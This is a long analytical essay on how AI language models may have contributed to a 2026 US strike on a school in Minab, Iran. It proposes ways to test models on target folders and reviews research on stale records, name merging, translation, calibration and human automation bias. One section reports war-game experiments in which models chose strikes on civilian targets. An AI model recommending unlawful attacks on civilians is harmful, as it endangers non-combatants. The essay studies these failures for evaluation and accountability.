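*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported growing pressure from Congress in July. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the nearly finished report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, when Newsweek published *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). By comparison, the Pentagon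 took less than a month to accept responsibility for the mistaken Kabul strike of 2021 and describe what had happened.

### Conflicting accounts of AI's role

In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame. They thought new technology was an unlikely cause and human error a likely one. The Times also reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. This is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's statement that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, for which The Decoder cites only "earlier reports".

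Albergotti went further the following week, reporting that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the analysts who compile target lists. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. Reuters had found it in a scan of Iranian business listings. His argument is plausible for a system instructed to search such sources, but it does not apply to one that receives the official database entry and treats it as correct. He also wrote that the early suspicion of AI had "turned out to be wrong", although the investigating officer did not submit a report until weeks later.

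By September, officials involved in the internal review were telling Bloomberg that the causes included over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Some headlines presented this as the Pentagon's conclusion, such as IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). The Pentagon has published no such finding, and over-reliance on AI is a human error. Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems had largely performed as programmed in the war, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

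These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Officials in March mostly explained where the wrong information came from, while Bloomberg's sources also explained why nobody caught it. An old entry can be a human error that people then miss because they trust software too much. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

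No public evidence shows that a language model introduced the error, and the timing makes it unlikely. The building had become a school by about 2016 and the analyst wrote the note in 2019, but the US military began adding language models to its targeting software only in late 2024. Even if planners put the school on the strike list in the last weeks before the war, the wrong label was probably much older.

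A model could still have passed the error on by retrieving the Minab entry, summarising it without the warning about its age, or ranking it above targets with better evidence. It might equally have had nothing to do with this target. No one has published a Claude prompt, summary or ranking about the school.

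## Testing the language model on the tasks it performs

Even without records of what a language model did in the Iran war, an evaluator can give a model a folder like the one on the Minab school and see what it writes. This tests the model alone, before any person reviews its output.

Researchers have published many tests of this kind since 2025, nearly all on civilian material such as medical records, sanctions lists and business files. The tests show that language models often leave out important facts and rely on outdated documents. Error rates also vary so much between tasks that no published figure can substitute for the rate in targeting.

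### Introducing, passing on and removing errors

A model introduces an error when its output is wrong even though its sources are right. It might invent a detail, mistranslate a phrase or merge the records of two people. It passes on an error when it repeats an outdated or false report. It removes an error when, for example, it flags that a map lists a reported naval building as a school.

A language model can introduce an error, remove one that was in its sources, or pass it on. An overall accuracy score mixes these effects, so each needs its own rate. The introduction rate is the share of cases with correct sources in which the output is wrong. Among cases in which a source is wrong, the removal rate is the share in which the model corrects or flags the error, and the pass-on rate is the share in which it repeats the error. These two rates can add up to less than 100 percent because a model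 sometimes replaces one error with another.

If e is the share of folders that contain an error at the start, r the removal rate and i the introduction rate, then:

share of folders wrong afterwards = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)i

Suppose a model handles 1,000 folders, with a removal rate of 40 percent and an introduction rate of 2 percent:

| | 5% of folders wrong at the start | 1% of folders wrong at the start |
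|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the model | 50 | 10 |
| Errors removed | 20 | 4 |
| Errors introduced | 19 | about 20 |
| Wrong after the model | 49 | about 26 |

In the first column, 19 of the 49 wrong folders were right until the model handled them, but the total barely changes, so an evaluator who compared only the totals would miss the model's effect. In the second column, the same model more than doubles the number of errors, because good records leave it few errors to correct and many correct folders that it can make wrong. An evaluator therefore can't tell whether the model helps without knowing the quality of the database as well as the model's rates.

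The removal rate depends on what else is in the folder. If the model receives only the stale entry, it cannot discover the school and can at most point out the entry's age. Evaluators should report these cases separately from those in which another document contradicts the error. Otherwise a model could score poorly because the folder lacked the evidence, or well because every error was easy to spot.

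### Building the test

The evaluator first has to define the task narrowly, for example "summarise this folder for a targeting board in 200 words" or "state who uses this building now". The model should get the same kinds of documents, search tools and instructions as in real use, because a test with tidier material would overstate its performance.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, measured how irrelevant documents affect models' accuracy, using 41 questions about invented finance and insurance files. Six models answered each question up to three times with only the relevant documents, and up to three times with a full set of files that included irrelevant ones. All six did worse with the full set. Accuracy fell from 83 to 79 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from 89 to 78 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5, and from 85 to 68 percent for Google's Gemini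 3.1 Pro.

The number of linked look-ups mattered even more. With the full set of files, the models answered 92 to 100 percent of the questions correctly when the answer took two look-ups, but only 38 to 71 percent when it took five. The exact levels are uncertain because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers that were worded differently. Connecting the Minab entry with the analyst's 2019 note would have required searching a second tool, finding the note and recognising that both referred to the same building. A test that gives the model both documents together skips most of these steps.

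Next, the evaluator needs cases with known answers. Real folders are the most realistic, but the answers must come from a source other than the database that supplied the folder. Otherwise, a model that repeated a stale entry would be marked correct. Famous cases may also appear in the model's training data. A model might warn about the school in Minab because its name appeared there, so the evaluator should change names, dates and coordinates. Sánchez avoided both problems by writing the files from scratch, which made it possible to trace every fact to a document.

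The evaluator then plants seeded errors of each kind, along with some folders that contain none:

| Seeded error | What the folder contains | Good output | Effect tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A recent, accurate entry for a naval building | Reports a naval building and raises no false doubt | Introducing |
| Outdated record, contradicted | A 2013 entry for a naval building and a 2019 note about a school | Reports the conflict and gives the later note prominence | Passing on or removing |
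| Outdated record, uncontradicted | The 2013 entry alone | States the entry's age and that nothing newer confirms it | Passing on or removing |
| False report | An informant's claim that a house stores weapons, and video that shows a family living there | Attributes the claim to the informant and mentions the family | Passing on or removing |
| Shared name | Records of two men with the same name and different fathers | Keeps the records apart | Introducing |
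| Ambiguous word | A call in dialect that uses a word with an innocent and a military meaning | Gives both meanings | Introducing |
| Easily missed warning | A long observation log with one line about children | Mentions the children | Introducing, by omission |

*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a test built on simulated company files, shows one way to produce many of the contradicted records. Its developers gave a model two nearly identical documents, one of which replaced the other, and had it write a question that required working out which was current. The scoring guide for each question also listed facts designed to catch answers that gave only the outdated information.

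Folders without errors are just as necessary as folders with them. In *PerHalluEval* (2025), a test in Persian, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rejected 99.1 percent of false summaries but accepted only 65.5 percent of correct ones. At those rates, if five of every 100 summaries were false, it would flag those five and about 33 of the 95 correct ones, so only 13 percent of its warnings would point to a real error.

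### Repeating the test with small changes

One run per folder is too few, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Copilot changed its answers about military uses for no apparent reason, and calls for extensive testing before any military application. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a model labeled 200 add-ons for AI agents at the setting that should make its output most repeatable. Eleven labels still changed between identical runs, and 18 changed when the researchers reworded the instructions. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites larger variation in an experiment by Atil and colleagues, where the accuracy of five models varied by up to 15 percent between runs.

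If a model drops a warning in one run out of 20, a single run will usually miss the problem, and even 20 runs have only a 64 percent chance of showing it. The evaluator should report both the average over all runs and the number of folders that produced a dangerous summary in at least one run, because a commander normally sees only one output.

The evaluator should vary the wording of the request and the order of the documents. Moving a building's school registration from page 2 to page 40 doesn't make the building any more likely to be a military target, so if the model's conclusion changes, at least one of its conclusions is wrong.

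Other conditions have to stay fixed, including the current date, which is easy to overlook. Some providers insert it into a model's hidden instructions (*Dating the Model*, 2026), so two evaluators who run the same test in different months may give the model different inputs. This could matter a great deal with stale records, since the model can't judge how old a record is without today's date.

### Scoring what the model leaves out

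Omissions are harder for a reader to catch than false statements, because the summary contains nothing to check. A summary of the analysts' observations in Uruzgan could have left out the children and still been accurate in every sentence. The evaluator should therefore list the facts each summary must contain before running the test, and give the most weight to those that could change the decision.

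Medical researchers have examined omissions closely, because leaving out an allergy can kill a patient. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed possible omissions in 25 model-written summaries of hospital stays. Both agreed on at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of them. The sample is too small to establish a general omission rate, and most people would leave something out of a summary too. But the result suggests that evaluators should expect omissions in most summaries and concentrate on how serious they are.

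The result of the same experiment depended heavily on the checking method. The clinicians also reviewed candidate omissions from a rival checker based on GPT-5 mini, and both confirmed the same omission in only 12 of the 25 summaries. An evaluator who relied on that checker might have concluded that about half of the summaries were complete. The clinicians also often disagreed with each other. At least one considered 141 of the first checker's 250 candidates meaningful, but both did so for only 71.

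Automatic checkers seem to do better with invented statements. The checker in *CARE* (2026) flagged 73 of 83 sentences that clinicians had marked as invented in medical summaries. It missed the other 12 percent, so people still have to check a sample of the sentences it passed.

Evaluators also need a rule for scoring inferences. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) criticises tests that count every conclusion absent from the source as an invention, because doctors are supposed to draw conclusions from what patients tell them. Intelligence analysts draw conclusions too, but there is good reason to be stricter in targeting. If "four people digging" in the log becomes "four fighters planting a bomb" in the summary, the summary contains the inference that led to several of the mistaken strikes described earlier. A fair rule would accept "possibly planting a bomb" if the summary also reports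 the digging, and count the inference as an error if it replaces the observation.

### Faithful summaries of incomplete sources

Invented or unsupported statements remain a common fault of recent models. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, examined 1,800 summaries that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote of 200 clinical trials. Unsupported claims were the main problem with all three models. Connecting them to a database of medical knowledge raised an automatic faithfulness score by only 0.013, though the increase was statistically significant.

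A summary can also be faithful to sources that lack what the reader needs. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, Kumar (2026) had two DeepSeek V4 models write situation reports on five natural disasters from social media posts, then compared 261 of these reports with 121 by humanitarian organisations. This is closer to intelligence work than most tests, because the models had to work out what was happening from scattered and partly unreliable messages. The machine reports looked complete when scored on a checklist of 15 kinds of information. On Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, the best of them averaged 0.827 out of 1 and the professional reports 0.821, a difference that chance could easily explain.

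Across the three main disasters, the machine reports contained only 5 to 11 percent of the numbers that official reports gave on the same day. Most of the missing numbers were not in the posts, so the models could not have reported them. An evaluator who compared the output only with the truth, and not with the sources, would mistake those missing numbers for omissions by the model.

But in every comparison Kumar made, the machine reports stated their date, issuing organisation and authority less often than the professional reports did. Omitting these details would be especially harmful in a target folder. A reader who sees "naval storage building" without "entry last revised in 2013" may not realise that the record could be out of date.

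### Outdated and conflicting documents

The best evidence on stale records comes from *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026). The researchers collected 317 questions whose official answers had changed, covering medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They first asked a model each question without any documents. If it answered correctly, they gave it an outdated document and asked again, to see whether it would abandon the correct answer.

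The models often gave up correct answers when shown an outdated document. In one comparison on medical questions, a Llama model gave up 30 percent of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37 percent. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66 and 75 percent. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, gave up 74 of 83 correct medical answers, or 89 percent. A targeting system might well instruct its model to rely on the official database, a sensible instruction that becomes dangerous when the database is wrong.

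These percentages can't be used as pass-on rates for targeting. The models in the experiment had learned the right answer in training, but training data would rarely cover what a particular building in Minab is used for. A model could therefore pass on a stale entry more often than these models did, or less often if the folder also contains a newer document that contradicts the entry. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), a model scored 74.2 out of 100 on questions whose sources included outdated or false information, and 80.3 when the researchers told it what kind of conflict to expect.

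Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether dates help. For 50 of the changed answers, they showed four models the same old document twice, once with a date on which it was still valid and once with a later date. The dates alone made little difference. But when the prompt included the date the document stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model switched in 47 cases when this date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

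This suggests an easy way to improve target databases. A note such as "recorded in 2013" may do little to make a model cautious. A warning such as "do not use after 2018 without a new image" may do much more, provided the software passes it to the model along with the entry. The parallel is imperfect, because the researchers told the models in their prompts that the old answer no longer applied, whereas an overdue review means only that the building's use is unknown.

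Sorting the documents by date is a weaker remedy. It reduced the share of overturned answers by 5 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could put the outdated document first. If the database recorded each failed review of the Minab building as an update, sorting by date would have made the false entry look current.

### Two people with the same name

Merging two people's records can turn a civilian into a proposed target even when both records are accurate. Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *OpenSanctions Pairs*, using lists of people, companies and ships under international sanctions. Human analysts had already decided which records belonged together. One pair was two men named Khalid Mehmood, both on Pakistan's list of banned persons. An existing rule-based program gave them a match score of 0.98 out of 1, although they have different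 fathers and identity numbers.

The published results give each type of error as a share of all pairs. Dividing by the number of pairs that really were different, or really were the same, gives more useful rates:

| | Different entities wrongly merged | Matching records wrongly kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 62% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 6% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 8% |

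The language models avoided most of the older program's false merges, which is good evidence that a model can reduce errors as well as add them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the program, because its developers set it to suggest every possible match and leave the rest to analysts. The test also included only pairs similar enough to be worth comparing, so 62 percent is not the program's false-merge rate for records in general.

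Claude Opus 4.5 made the fewest false merges of the four but missed the most matches. In sanctions screening, a missed match may let a banned person open a bank account. In targeting, a false merge is usually more dangerous, because it can attach a militant's history to someone else. But a missed match can also be deadly if the missing record shows that the person has quit the armed group.

Instructions can shift this balance. Smith and colleagues told the models to treat two records as the same entity unless they found proof of a difference, and not to count missing information as a difference. That makes sense for lists with many gaps and spelling variants. The same instruction applied to a target folder would merge the records of two men whenever nobody had recorded their fathers' names.

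How much information a model has about each person matters at least as much. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, asked five models whether pairs of names from the history of the Mongol world referred to the same person. Five of the pairs were different people with identical names. Given only the names, the models got all 25 decisions on these pairs wrong. Given descriptions from historical sources, they got 24 right and abstained on the other. But names still caused errors in one small model, Qwen3-8B, which correctly told ten pairs apart from the descriptions alone and then wrongly merged them when it was also given the names. The test folders should therefore range from full biographies to little more than a name and a phone number.

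### Translating dialect

Machine translation was behind one of the Israeli errors described earlier, in which software confused a payment with part of a grenade launcher. Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026), in *LQM*, tested six language models on seven Arabic dialects, using transcribed television dialogue. Native speakers marked every error in a sample of translations as minor, major or critical, which cost 1, 5 or 25 points. The score is:

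score = 100 × (1 − total points ÷ number of words)

The lowest possible score is zero. A ten-word sentence scores 90 with one minor error, 50 with one major error, and zero with one critical error.

For Palestinian Arabic into English, the scores ranged from 63 for Command R7B to 79 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best scores for Yemeni and Mauritanian were 73 and 64. A good result in one dialect is therefore weak evidence about another. None of these scores covers Persian, which matters for a war in Iran.

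The kinds of error are more informative for targeting than the scores. Of 6,113 errors in translations into and out of the dialects, 9.4 percent concerned the names of people, places or organisations. Omissions made up 5.8 percent, additions 4.3 percent and inventions 3.1 percent. Another 2.0 percent came from choosing the wrong sense of an ambiguous word, the kind of mistake the Israeli officer described. These percentages are shares of all the errors, so they don't show how often a translated call would contain such an error.

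An automatic measure of translation quality correlated only weakly with the human scores (0.29), so an evaluator who can't find speakers of the dialect can't simply use software instead. Results would probably be worse on intercepted calls, because the researchers used transcripts that people had prepared, not noisy phone recordings.

### Whether the stated confidence can be trusted

A model that makes errors is less dangerous if it signals which answers are doubtful. *Blind Spots* (2026) uses two common measures of calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Overconfidence is the average stated confidence minus the share of correct answers. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result:

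Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of answers, p is the stated confidence in an answer as a number from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Suppose three models each identify ten buildings and get seven right:

| | Stated confidence | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% for all ten | 20 points | 0.25 |
| Model B | 70% for all ten | 0 points | 0.21 |
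| Model C | 95% for the seven right answers, 20% for the three wrong ones | 2.5 points | 0.014 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated on average, but a reviewer can't use its confidence to tell which three buildings to check again. Model C is slightly overconfident but far more useful. An evaluator should therefore measure both whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy on average and whether its confidence is lower for wrong answers.

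In Sánchez's test with the full set of files, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 answers with at least 90 percent confidence. Its confidence in them averaged 98 percent, but 81 percent were right. Fable 5's confidence was more informative. It was right 89 percent of the time when its confidence was 90 percent or more, and 65 percent of the time when its confidence was in the 80s. The faulty grader may explain part of the gap between confidence and accuracy for both models.

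Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found a much larger gap. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open problems in geometry that it had at least an even chance of solving. It estimated its chance of success at 62 percent on average, but solved about 10 percent. Choosing the problems with the highest estimates probably widened the gap, because many of those estimates were likely to be too high. But the targets at the top of a ranked list are selected in the same way.

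Newer models can be well calibrated on some tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, while some other models were overconfident by almost 30 points. But in geometry, a closely related version of that model gave estimates of its own chances that were off by about 50 points. Calibration on one task is apparently a poor guide to calibration on another, so an evaluator has to measure it on target folders.

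High accuracy does not guarantee that a model's stated confidence is reliable. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which covered 15 models and 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing an author's age, which requires judging a person from indirect signs. For five of them, confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, or was even lower. Commanders have little reason to rank targets by a model's stated confidence unless a test on similar material shows that it is reliable.

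### Drinkall's war games

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports an experiment in which language models chose targets for military strikes in 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each crisis, one model played six fictional nations over 14 turns. Each turn, it chose up to three actions per nation from a menu of 30. Fifteen of these were strikes, five each on military targets, civilian targets and dual-use targets such as power stations.

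Gemini 2.5 attacked at least one civilian target in 16.7 percent of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in 66.7 percent. The choices also became more harmful as the crises went on. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate how many civilians each strike on a civilian or dual-use target would kill. The average estimate rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

The game measures what models choose when every target is named for them, so these percentages are not error rates in identifying targets. A model could refuse every strike on a target identified as a hospital and still cause a hospital to be bombed by describing it as a barracks based on an old record.

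The share of runs with at least one civilian strike also sounds more alarming than the share of actions that were civilian strikes. Six nations with three actions each per turn can take 252 actions in a 14-turn run. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run, or 1.4 percent of the actions if the nations used all 252. That is still a lot of attacks on refugee camps and hospitals, but a longer game would have produced a higher share of runs with at least one, even if the model behaved the same way.

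Drinkall acknowledges that a menu in which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the simulation left out the uncertain information of real wars. The developers have since replaced all three models. The study is still useful for testing whether some models recommend unlawful attacks more readily than others under the same conditions. The difference between Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 was large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

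### Do public tests apply to classified systems?

Military officials could object that all this evidence concerns the wrong systems, because a classified model may have special training, better documents, stricter instructions and software that checks its output. Drinkall concedes that his results do not predict how models adapted for military use will behave. He thinks the risks could plausibly survive retraining, because developers find it hard to remove what a model has learned, but his experiment did not test this.

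The objection is right about error rates. In the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, outdated documents overturned between 17 and 91 percent of correct answers, depending on the model and the subject. If the rate varies that much between software and medical questions, nobody can guess it for a classified targeting database.

The kinds of error carry over better. In the same experiments, outdated documents overturned some correct answers in all 16 combinations of four openly available models and four subjects. A military model would probably be vulnerable too unless it had some specific protection, such as expiry dates that it can see and must obey. People with access to the system can test such a protection by planting stale entries in copies of real folders. Public research gives them reason to include men with the same name, ambiguous words and easily missed warnings as well. Outsiders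 can also use that research to ask specific questions, even if the answers stay secret.

The results of a classified test would go out of date if the model changed. *PromptResponse* cites a finding that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent between March and June 2023, although its name stayed the same. Evaluators therefore have to record the exact version they tested and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, its instructions or the databases it searches.

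## How often human reviewers catch a wrong recommendation

When a commander has to approve each proposed target, a language model's mistake normally leads to a strike only if human reviewers miss it. An evaluator can measure the reviewers' catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations they stop, but no military has published one. In two experiments with AI-written answers, doctors caught about a third of the errors, and West Point cadets probably did better on a simpler task.

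There is also little research on how often intelligence analysts catch wrong recommendations. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research, calls human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI in that field. The only directly relevant evidence it found was a very small test in which experts accepted deceptive reports on cyber threats as often as authentic ones.

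### Trusting a wrong machine and overriding a right one

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two kinds of error caused by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output unchecked. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong guidance, for example by approving a strike on a school that the software lists as a naval building. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. If staff at Central Command left the Minab entry unchecked because they expected Maven to flag old records, they made an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output even when it is the better guide.

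Two accidents in 2003 showed the danger of automation bias. Patriot air defence batteries fired on friendly aircraft, one of them a British Tornado, and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, trace the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. They also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings, so the crews on duty were only partly at fault.

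The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own wrong judgment.

A general instruction to trust machines less might have prevented the Patriot accidents, but it would not have saved the airliner. Too much distrust of software that proposes a target leads to a delayed or missed strike, while distrust of a warning that something may not be a target can kill civilians. The warnings on outdated Iranian entries were of this second kind, although commanders may have bypassed them out of haste rather than distrust. A test of reviewers should therefore include correct warnings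 as well as wrong proposals.

### Ability to spot errors and readiness to object

Reviewers can raise their catch rate without getting any better at spotting errors, simply by rejecting more of everything. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) apply to searches for rare objects in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person tells two kinds of case apart. The criterion, written c, measures how much evidence the person needs before responding. For a reviewer of proposed targets:

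d′ = z(share of wrong recommendations stopped) − z(share of correct recommendations stopped)

c = −½ × [z(share of wrong recommendations stopped) + z(share of correct recommendations stopped)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 80 percent becomes 0.84. Three invented reviewers show the difference:

| | Wrong recommendations stopped | Correct recommendations stopped | d′ | c |
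|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Reviewer B | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Reviewer C | 80% | 80% | 0 | −0.84 |

Reviewers A and B are almost equally good at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, but B needs stronger evidence before objecting. Reviewer C has the same catch rate as A but cannot tell correct recommendations from wrong ones at all. In 1,000 recommendations of which 50 are wrong, A lets ten wrong ones through and blocks 190 correct ones, while B lets 25 through and blocks about 48. Which of the two is better depends on how much worse a wrongful strike is than blocking a correct recommendation, so an evaluator has to report both how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations and how often they block correct ones.

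### Why rare errors get through

People miss things more often when those things are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect. Caruso and colleagues explain that people remain about as able to recognise the target, but their criterion shifts and they need more evidence before they report one, which is the difference between reviewer A and reviewer B in the example above.

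Reviewers can become less careful when a model is more accurate. Suppose a model makes 100 wrong recommendations in every 1,000, and reviewers stop 80 of them, leaving 20 wrongful approvals. An improved version makes only 40, but if reviewers get used to its being right and stop only 20 of those, there are still 20 wrongful approvals. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

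Whether this happens in targeting may depend on what reviewers learn about their past decisions. In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, rare targets made people more reluctant to respond only if they received feedback on their answers. Without feedback, people's readiness to respond stayed about the same or increased. Nobody has tested how feedback affects targeting reviewers. They seldom find out whether an identification was right, which might protect them. But because damage reports can record a strike on the wrong building as a success, reviewers may also receive false confirmation, which would push them towards approving.

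Checking less can also be a reasonable response to incentives. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a case in which a reviewer can check nine lines of a financial statement at three minutes each, and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking every line takes 27 minutes, so it saves time only if more than 4.5 percent of statements contain an error. A force that counts every delayed target but seldom investigates misidentifications gives its reviewers more reason to avoid delays than to catch errors, so they may check less. Training them to be more alert would not change that incentive.

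### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants compared the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback, then had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with some features partly or completely hidden.

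After each answer, participants usually received a recommendation and could change their minds. The survey said it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being tested and trained. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. These variations made eight kinds of advice, and in a ninth condition participants received no advice.

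Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds that allowed it. When the advice came from an AI, those with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. Participants who had failed every practice round switched more than 25 percent of the time on AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score.

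But switching does not by itself show automation bias, because some of the advice was right. The average participant also had good reason to take advice, having identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have produced 2.5.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring automation bias by separating right advice from wrong. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 percent of the rounds with AI advice, and the survey group did so in 9.0 percent. The advice was wrong in about half of these rounds, so when it was wrong, cadets switched to it about 8 percent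 of the time and the survey group about 18 percent. A statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI gave almost the same figures.

The catch rates were probably lower than the 92 and 82 percent these figures suggest, because participants who had already chosen the wrong answer could not switch to it and so did not count as misled. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent. If their initial answers in the test were equally accurate, about 69 percent of the cadets' answers and 34 percent of the public's were right after wrong advice. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

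The reported rates of algorithm aversion, 44 percent for cadets and 45 percent for the public, don't show how often people rejected good advice. They cover nearly nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice, apparently because they include everyone who was already right and had nothing to change.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better results, but say they cannot prove it. Their statistical analysis only partly supports the idea, since a person's background in AI had no significant effect after controlling for who was a cadet. Cadets also responded more to the description of the adviser. They switched 8.5 percent of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, while the description made little difference to the public. Relying on such descriptions is sensible if they are true, but in this experiment they were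 unrelated to whether the advice was right. A false claim of extensive testing would therefore probably have influenced cadets more than the public.

Other limits affect how far the results apply to a targeting cell. The course director emailed 529 cadets, and 236 volunteered to take the survey for a very small amount of course credit. It lasted about 12 minutes, too short to tire anyone, and respondents had no commander demanding targets and no lives at stake. The public answered in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. About half of the advice was wrong, so respondents would expect errors much more readily than they would from a system that is usually right. The survey also could not measure errors of omission, the kind that may have occurred over Minab.

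### When reviewers cannot check the evidence

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reported much greater deference. In the first experiment, 135 participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked as showing enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall which mark it had. A humanoid robot gave its own answer, which was random without their knowledge, and participants could change theirs before deciding whether to fire a missile.

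When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time, and accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent. Accuracy would have fallen to about 46 percent if they had reversed regardless of whether they were right, so they retained some judgment. Those who reversed were no more confident afterwards than before, at about 48 out of 100.

Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real targeting procedures, and it mostly tested memory. But the reviewer had no way to settle a disagreement, as when reviewing a model's summary without the original video, whereas the cadets could look at the aircraft again. Research in medicine also suggests that being able to check matters, since people defer more to software when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

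### Doctors who received wrong advice

The best evidence on professionals comes from medicine. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) that closely resembles reviewing a model-written summary. Twenty primary care doctors received 18 patient messages with AI-written replies that they could edit before sending. Four replies contained errors. The doctors missed two-thirds of these on average, and only one doctor corrected all four. Even so, 90 percent of the doctors said the drafts were trustworthy.

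In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), doctors caught omissions about as often as false statements. That may not hold in targeting. A doctor can notice from general medical knowledge that a reply lacks a warning, but nothing in a summary of a naval site would suggest that it had left out a school.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then with a language model's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent with the model, as 110 answers changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. But the published counts imply that the model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctors had answered 48 of those 92 correctly on their own (52 percent). After seeing the model's wrong answer, they answered 31 correctly,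 a catch rate of 34 percent.

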